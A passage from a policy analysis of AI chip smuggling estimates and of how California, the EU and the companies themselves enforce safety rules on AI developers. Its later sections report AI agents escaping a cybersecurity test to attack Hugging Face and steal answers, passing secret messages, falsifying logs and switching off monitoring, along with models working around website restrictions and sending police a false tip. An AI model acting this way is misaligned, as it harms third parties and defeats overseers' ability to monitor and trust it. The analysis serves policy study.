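The January relaxation could reduce smuggling by giving buyers a cheaper legal alternative. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of the trade, suggests that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A Chinese company that can get an H200 legally has little reason to pay that much. Fewer violations would also give investigators more time for each remaining case, which in the capacity model makes each violation riskier for the violator.

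The H20 case gives this argument some support. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was restricted. When the US government lifted the restriction, demand on the grey market appeared to fall. But legal sales reduce demand for smuggled chips only if the buyers' government also allows them, and the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered afterwards.

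Smugglers had also moved on to better chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 they brought in roughly equal numbers of H100-generation and B200-generation chips. It counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the newer chips supplied about 70% of the smuggled computing power. Even if legal sales had replaced every older chip smuggled that year, smuggled computing power would have fallen by less than a third.

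A legal chip is as useful to China as a smuggled one. If a legal trade of 150,000 H200s a year replaced 50,000 smuggled ones, the violations would disappear, but China would get three times as many chips. The H20 was a weak chip, but by the time the US restricted it, China had legally imported enough of them to match the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers supplied in all of 2024.

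Legalising chip sales lets the enforcer learn how many chips go to whom and attach conditions to their sale. It makes sense if the government no longer thinks a chip is worth withholding. But legalising sales as a remedy for weak enforcement mostly gives up the rule, much as the EU's governments did with their deficit rules.

### How many chips got through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an influential early estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled small front companies and larger cloud providers separately. For each kind, it chose a range for the number of smugglers and the size of their orders, relying on press reports where it could. A computer then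 drew values from these ranges many times, and the estimate is the spread of the resulting totals.

They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. If the sellers' claims about their stock were true, about 100,000 H100s were on offer. The researchers called this information patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power was smuggled into China across 2024 and 2025, instead of the number of chips. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. It is 90% confident that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

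Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the known allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000.

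The adjustment for undiscovered smuggling affects the estimate most. Suppose 150,000 of the H100-equivalents on the list reached China. The true total is about 190,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80% of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI considered this whole range plausible and used a median of 25%. It based that figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

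The American server maker Supermicro, whose employees face charges, and Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, account for almost 90% of the list. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, though Epoch AI considers it possible that none are. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that there was no indication that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia chips out of the country, but his trade ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

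A third method uses customs records. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because an exporter has to hide a forbidden shipment from Malaysian customs, while the Chinese buyer has less to hide since selling these chips is legal inside China.

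Such gaps also have innocent causes. If a server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries may classify or value the same goods differently, and a server may contain no restricted chips. The comparison would also miss any shipment that carried a false description in both countries.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
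|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | About 660,000 |
| Juniewicz | Gap in server trade between Malaysia and China, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion |

These three results do not all measure the same quantity. In Epoch AI's comparison, its 2024 figure of 169,000 chips was fairly close to CNAS's 136,000. But Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, and both relied on many of the same newspaper investigations, so an error in that reporting would affect both. The trade gap is more independent, but it covers only one route, and it would include Megaspeed's missing chips if they had gone from Malaysia to China. Adding the trade gap to the other estimates would count some chips twice.

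Researchers can directly document only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched shipping data for restricted Nvidia chips going to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, which is less than 0.5% of the Malaysian trade gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so its count would miss shipments by smugglers careful enough to leave the names out.

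### Enforcement staff and political will

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces all the export controls that the Department of Commerce administers, on everything from AI chips to car software, with 299 enforcement positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, gave these figures to a House committee in July 2026 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said its enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and asked for 669 positions, 65 officials abroad and an enforcement budget of $301 million instead of $122 million. His request would little more than double the unit, which he thought should be "orders of magnitude larger". Kessler had a reason to describe his staff as overworked, since he was asking for money, but he was also admitting that his agency leaves leads unexamined, which is useful information for smugglers.

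The bureau imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and Kessler said that in 2026 it had already doubled the previous year's administrative penalties. The increase is little evidence of tougher enforcement on AI chips, though, because the three big settlements and fines he described concerned equipment for making chips, software for designing them, and micro-electronics and car software.

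Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, described a much less active bureau in a letter two weeks later. She wrote that it had added no companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, since October 2025, after adding 465 entries in 2023. It had reportedly declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. It had also suspended for a year a rule that barred listed companies from buying through firms they partly own. Warren opposes the administration and took several of these claims from press reports, but the listing dates are public and can be checked. Failing to update the list is a serious weakness because smugglers keep registering new companies.

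Warren also pointed out that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Both of the year's rule changes, case-by-case review and new licence requirements for five countries, add to the work of the staff who process these applications. Legalisation therefore shifts some of the burden from investigators to licensing staff.

More staff would not have solved the bureau's best-known case, the Megaspeed investigation. According to a joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began to investigate in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed the chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Seventeen months later, the two departments were still promising to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

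Criminal investigations of this size often take years, but diplomacy may also have slowed the government's response. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. If so, the delay had little to do with enforcement capacity and resembled the tolerance that governments often show towards treaty breaches. The government then did not leave the drafting of its November rule to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

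### The prosecutions

By November 2026 the Department of Justice had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office. It put the alleged smuggling at "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The following cases have public figures:

| Case | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| Supermicro employees (March 2026) | $2.5 billion of servers diverted |
| Owner of a California technology company (October 2026) | More than $300 million of servers smuggled |
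| Three people who ordered 750 servers (March 2026) | About $170 million of servers ordered |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s |
| Janford Realtor (November 2025) | 400 A100s, an older chip |

The California figure comes from the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the two March cases, and Epoch AI lists the chip counts for the smaller ones. The cases are similar in that a company with an apparently legitimate purpose buys the hardware, false documents conceal its destination, and intermediaries in a third country send it on.

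These cases add up to about $3.1 billion if an H100 costs $25,000. The Supermicro case accounts for $2.5 billion of that. The indictment expressly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, although prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth got there. Counting only the $510 million lowers the total to about $1.1 billion. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal 2026) reports a lower total for four of the cases, so it cannot have counted the full Supermicro amount.

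The total value of these cases can be roughly compared with the value of all smuggled chips. The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate are worth $11.7 billion, and the cases cover 26% of that, or 9% with the lower figure for Supermicro. With the higher Supermicro figure, the cases cover 11% of Epoch AI's highest estimate and 60% of its lowest.

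Epoch AI estimated total smuggling partly by assuming that about a quarter of it had come to light. Dividing the known cases by that total mostly reproduces the assumption, so the 26% is not a detection probability. Some of the shipments in the newer cases may also date from 2026, which the estimate does not cover. Prosecutors have proved few of the charges so far. Faisal counted two guilty pleas among 11 defendants. The chips in the Hao Global case, which led to a plea deal, are about 0.3% of Epoch AI's median total.

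Becker's condition can be used to estimate what share would be enough. The law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so CNAS calculated that several known smuggling deals from 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. A smuggler who sells chips at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price gains 50% to 100% of that price, before expenses. For the expected penalty to exceed that gain, the smuggler would need to face a 25% to 50% chance of paying the full amount, which is far higher than the proved cases suggest.

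That calculation leaves out prison, which an American executive probably fears more than a fine. It also assumes the government can collect the fine. A broker outside the United States, with a new company and few assets, may risk neither paying a fine nor going to prison.

Such brokers still depend on larger companies that have something to lose. When the Megaspeed affair became headline news in November 2026, the parent company of one Malaysian data-centre operator lost an eighth of its market value within a week. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled. One said that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation. The banks were also waiting for new US rules, so fear of investigation explains only part of the delay. But losing access to loans could easily cost a data centre more than a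 fine would, and it happens long before a trial.

Governments in the region have also begun to help. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country. In October 2026, it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that their owners had declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Cooperation between governments has been uneven, though. Singapore complained that its American counterparts had given it "limited information or assistance" in its own investigation of Megaspeed.

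### A steady leak or a growing one

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. This would be a threefold increase in a year, so the rate of smuggling does not appear to have been steady. The number of chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, and most of the remaining growth came from smugglers switching to the more powerful B200.

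The ranges around these figures overlap, so the data do not rule out a flat trend. The overlap alone is weak evidence against growth, because an error in the assumed detection rate would probably shift both years' figures in the same direction. The comparison would be more misleading if detection had improved between the two years. The largest case involves shipments from 2025, and if investigators looked harder that year, some of the apparent growth reflects better detection.

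Even if the growth is real, it does not show that enforcement has passed a tipping point. Smuggling could have grown in 2025 simply because the restriction on the H20 made smuggled chips more valuable to Chinese buyers. When the original cause of the growth goes away, smuggling should shrink again if it has only one equilibrium, but keep growing if it has passed a tipping point.

That test would need estimates for 2026, and the published ones stop at the end of 2025. Even with those estimates, the result would be hard to interpret, because during 2026 the government legalised some sales, charged most of the known defendants and restricted remote access. Any of these changes could explain a fall in smuggling. Epoch AI also thought that the disruption of several large operations might reduce smuggling.

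The evidence that could distinguish the two kinds of model is mixed. The government has brought more cases as the problem has grown, which should reduce violations. But investigators have more leads than they can follow, the blacklist has not kept up, and officials may have delayed action against a prominent suspect for diplomatic reasons. The leakage of chips probably increased up to 2025, but there is too little evidence to say whether that growth is self-reinforcing.

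The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days to obtain a licence. Those companies will want the computing power just as much afterwards, so the rule could increase smuggling in 2027, as the H20 restriction seems to have done in 2025.

### Whether the controls still bind

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, and the American share at 72%. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers have not closed this gap. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they moved about 3% of the world's total, and their customers paid well above the normal price. On this view, the controls work even though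 they are only partially enforced.

CNAS concluded that smuggling probably occurs on a scale that "significantly undermines" the controls. Smuggled chips may provide a third of China's computing power, or more than half at the top of Epoch AI's range. Chinese developers also depended heavily on foreign chips. CNAS examined 22 notable models developed entirely in China and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. It also cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* article which found that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at the time.

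The two sides mostly accept the same figures but disagree about what the controls are for. A leak of 3% of the world's supply is tolerable if the aim is to keep China's total computing power well below America's. But if the aim is to stop any Chinese developer from training a frontier model, the number of chips one developer can gather in one place matters more than the total. The median estimate of the leak would supply six clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, each large enough to reach SB 53's threshold in about a month.

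It is unclear whether such clusters exist. Many of the known deals involved a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and chips scattered among universities and small companies are of little use for training a frontier model. But Supermicro's servers made up half of the known total, and public records do not show who finally received most of them.

Such a leak would be an even bigger problem for an international cap on training. According to Epoch AI, 660,000 H100-equivalents is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If a cap missed 3% of the world's computing power, that could therefore be enough to supply a hidden frontier developer.

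## The record of safety duties on AI developers

Investigators can in principle count chips, but a developer's safety work leaves far fewer traces outside the company. Governments have therefore mostly let developers write their own safety rules and report on themselves. California and the EU have turned some of these rules into legal duties, but by early December 2026 neither had announced a fine for a violation.

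### Promises without penalties

Fifteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

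A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company with excellent security may prefer to reveal little about it. The AI Safety Index, whose reviewers gave no company more than a C+ in December 2025, has a similar weakness. Both studies are better measures of how much outsiders can check than of how often companies break their promises. The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for stricter AI rules.

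The safety frameworks that developers publish are easier to check, because many contain specific conditions. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for tougher rules, describes several disputed cases. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a specific honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, which may reflect more honest behaviour or training aimed at the test.

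Google promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced new model for those seven days, which is plausible but rests mainly on the timing.

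A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first announce any such change and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, the clause makes one developer's lapse a reason for another to lower its standards, which is how violations spread in the tipping-point models.

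Anthropic gave up more when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped a commitment to pause development. The policy had promised that if a model reached certain dangerous abilities, the company would put matching safeguards in place or pause. The new version added regular public risk reports. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. The English courts Becker describes seldom carried out death sentences for lesser crimes, and a developer that measures its own models has an even stronger reason than those courts to avoid a finding that would stop its work.

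Anthropic may have dropped its promise for a reason other than norm erosion, which results from seeing violations go unanswered. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it could not bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". By his account, keeping the promise had become a greater competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic might have dropped it even if every rival had kept its own promises.

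### Restraint without a fine in prospect

Companies have also paused work or shelved models when no regulator was about to fine them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. In September it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developer's intentions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

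The legal penalty alone cannot explain this decision, because SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be trivial next to the revenue from a leading model. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, California had announced an investigation in September, and customers have little use for an agent that deceives them. The episode is good evidence that something besides fines can stop a release, but it doesn't show that the same would happen in a quieter year or at a company with less public attention.

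Anthropic disclosed failures of its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The disclosure was valuable but slow. In July, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, The Business Times, 2026).

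Voluntary disclosure also lets the company control what outsiders learn. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the terms on which OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the July attack. They could study 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. Outsiders learned far more from the METR and Redwood report than they would have without one, but OpenAI had chosen its inspectors and limited what they could examine, much as the factories in Gujarat used to.

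### What California can punish

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check that evidence. On this view, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

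California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a large developer liable for four kinds of failure:

- It does not publish or submit a required document.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework.
- It does not report a critical safety incident.
- It does not follow its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, which called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. A misleading statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

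Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This is one of the law's most useful duties, because companies often use the most capable models internally before anyone else can try them. But the summaries are confidential, and the statute does not give the office the power to inspect developers to check them. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under other laws, but this helps only once the state suspects a problem.

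That suspicion could come from employees. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report violations to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

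### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that this classification required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53, which penalizes developers for not following their own frameworks.

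OpenAI defends itself in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. The card calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says OpenAI meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that the model was that autonomous, but the same passage acknowledges that the company has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

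OpenAI could not rule out that the model had high hacking ability, so it assumed the model did. It also could not properly measure the model's autonomy, but there it relied on substitute tests and expert judgement and concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. The Midas Project objected that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing long tasks unaided. OpenAI did monitor internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It concedes in the system card that such monitoring would be inadequate if the safeguards were required.

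Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous. He may be right, but a court would have to decide whether a company's stated intention can change the meaning of a rule it wrote. The ordinary practice is to clarify an unclear rule before relying on it, but OpenAI published its clarification with the model.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty had become public when California sued OpenAI over other conduct in November. A secret inquiry could still be under way, but it would deter other developers no more than having no inquiry at all, as with the missed audits in Lukyanov's model. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard.

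A second allegation followed in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

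OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and that the new document explains how its existing practices match legal requirements. This case looks simpler than the one in February because anyone can check whether a tier appears in a published document. Publishing a tier would also take very little effort, but each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards, so the burdensome part of compliance may be admitting that a model belongs in a high tier.

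### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, apparently to steal the test's answers. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of its most dangerous model unless someone is injured or killed as a result. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of model weights and loss of control of a model only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but only on the very large scale that the law's definition of that term requires.

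One clause of the definition does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered it unclear whether the attack met all these conditions. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it was not yet known whether they had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests might not apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to prove.

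In late August, after they wrote and after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The emergency office nevertheless told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a reasonable reading of a narrow statute, but it leaves the state relying on developers to volunteer information about near misses. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same gap.

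Another problem is that the 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so developers with poor monitoring have less to report. According to the state, OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests. OpenAI reported in October that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

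Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The definition of an incident is so narrow that a developer could file no reports all year and still comply fully with the reporting duty.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards, and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate protection. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

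The state also says that OpenAI, after admitting to more than 80 losses of control during testing, refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Without the missing details, the number of incidents does not establish how dangerous they were, because a loss of control could mean that an agent briefly opened a forbidden web page or that it broke into a database.

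OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and said the company would continue to share information with the state. Anthropic and Meta did report similar incidents, which supports his first point but does not answer the allegation that OpenAI withheld information from investigators. No court has yet ruled on either account.

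The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which allows the state to base a claim on breaches of other laws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. But the state has not presented this as the first SB 53 penalty case, and a victory might not settle what that law means.

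The possible penalty depends heavily on which law the state uses. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people deceived. The table applies different ways of counting to an invented figure of one million misled users.

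| Law and method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: one for each model released without risk tiers | 3 | $3 million |
| SB 53: one for each model and each category of danger | 12 | $12 million |
| Unfair competition: one for each loss of control, for both defendants | 160 | $400,000 |
| Unfair competition: one for each misled user, for both defendants | 2 million | $5 billion |

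A court is unlikely to impose the last figure in full, because judges can set less than the $2,500 maximum. Still, OpenAI may face far larger penalties under California's older consumer law than under the law written for frontier developers, at least where it has misled many people. Gallagher gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, and $12 million is less than 0.002% of that. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, and new restrictions on testing could hurt a company in a race more than the fines would.

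### Europe's first year of duties

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models applied for their first year without enforcement powers. The European Commission said that during this time it would treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they did not yet follow all of it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

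It is harder for outsiders to track compliance with the safety duties on the most advanced models than with the duty to publish training summaries. Providers send their detailed risk assessments to the AI Office, so researchers cannot count missing or inadequate ones the way AIAL counts missing summaries. If compliance improves after August 2026, only the AI Office will be able to measure the improvement, and only if it kept a record of what it received before then.

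The office sent its first formal requests for information only three weeks after it gained its powers. Under Article 101, a company that ignores a request, or gives incorrect or misleading information, faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks a safety duty. California, by contrast, has had to go to court while complaining that its subpoenas produced little. A developer in Europe has less to gain by saying as little as possible, provided the office is willing to fine companies for incomplete answers.

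About half of the office's 71 enforcement staff work in the unit that evaluates models. They may have to do for several developers what METR and Redwood did for one company over 18 days of activity. Their workload will depend heavily on whether the Act applies to what developers do before releasing a model.

The Act's text supports arguments both for and against covering such incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A developer could say that its agents were in a closed test and were never intended to reach the internet. The Commission could reply that a test that reaches another company's servers has become a test in the real world, or that the duty to manage risks covers a model's whole life. The July attack complicates the developer's argument because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well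 as an unreleased model, and OpenAI was releasing the GPT-5.6 family that summer. In October the Commission was still investigating whether the Act covers such incidents.

If the exemption applies, the Act would be weakest at the stage where the worst incidents of 2026 happened. If it does not, a small office will have to supervise conduct that companies can easily hide. OpenAI could also argue that the attack took place in July, a few weeks before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

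### Which weaknesses are visible

Vague duties are the best documented of these weaknesses. When critics accused xAI, Google and OpenAI of breaking their frameworks, each company replied mainly that the rule did not require what the critics thought it did. Most of the relevant facts were already public, and more inspectors would not have settled whether a coding model counts under a general limit, or whether "High" hacking ability triggers safeguards when the model lacks autonomy. In terms of Becker's condition, the chance of finding such a breach may be close to one while the chance of proving it stays low.

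The evidence that regulators lack capacity is weaker here than for chip exports, where the head of the enforcement agency told Congress that his staff had more leads than they could handle. California has given no comparable account of its SB 53 work. Its lawyers filed a major suit within four months of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack, so they can act when the state makes a case a priority. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months. Its small staff is a good reason to expect enforcement problems, but has not yet led to a backlog that outsiders can measure.

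Safety standards show some sign of falling, but there is little evidence on whether the cause is norm erosion or competitive pressure. If staff had stopped caring, they would probably have become quieter, but more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. However, signing an open letter is easier than reporting one's own employer. Better evidence may come from the anonymised summaries of whistleblower reports that California's Attorney General must publish each year from January 2027. A low number of reports in the first year would be hard to interpret, because few employees may know about the law.

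In California, enforcement followed an incident. Two detailed allegations that OpenAI had broken its own framework produced no public case, while the attack on Hugging Face led to subpoenas and a lawsuit. Prosecutors have good reasons to prefer a case with a victim, and the attack was far more serious than a missing risk tier. But if other developers expect this pattern to continue, they will judge the risk of skipping a safeguard by how likely that is to cause a visible accident.

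That chance can be small even when the danger is great. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a developer $20 million and leads to a public incident in 5% of cases, after which the developer loses $200 million through penalties and lost business. The expected loss is $10 million, less than the developer saves. To deter this by punishing only incidents, the state would have to raise the loss above $400 million. If the state could instead prove half of all violations before they led to an incident, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough, but SB 53 allows at most $1 million.

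## Setting monitoring and penalties for AI rules

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion can gain $300 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model six weeks early. California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, so the fine could not deter this developer even if the state caught every violation.

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. If skipping the test saves the company $300 million, skipping stops being profitable once the probability of detection reaches 20%, because the expected fine is then also $300 million. If the enforcer usually imposed a third of the maximum fine, the probability of detection would have to reach 60%.

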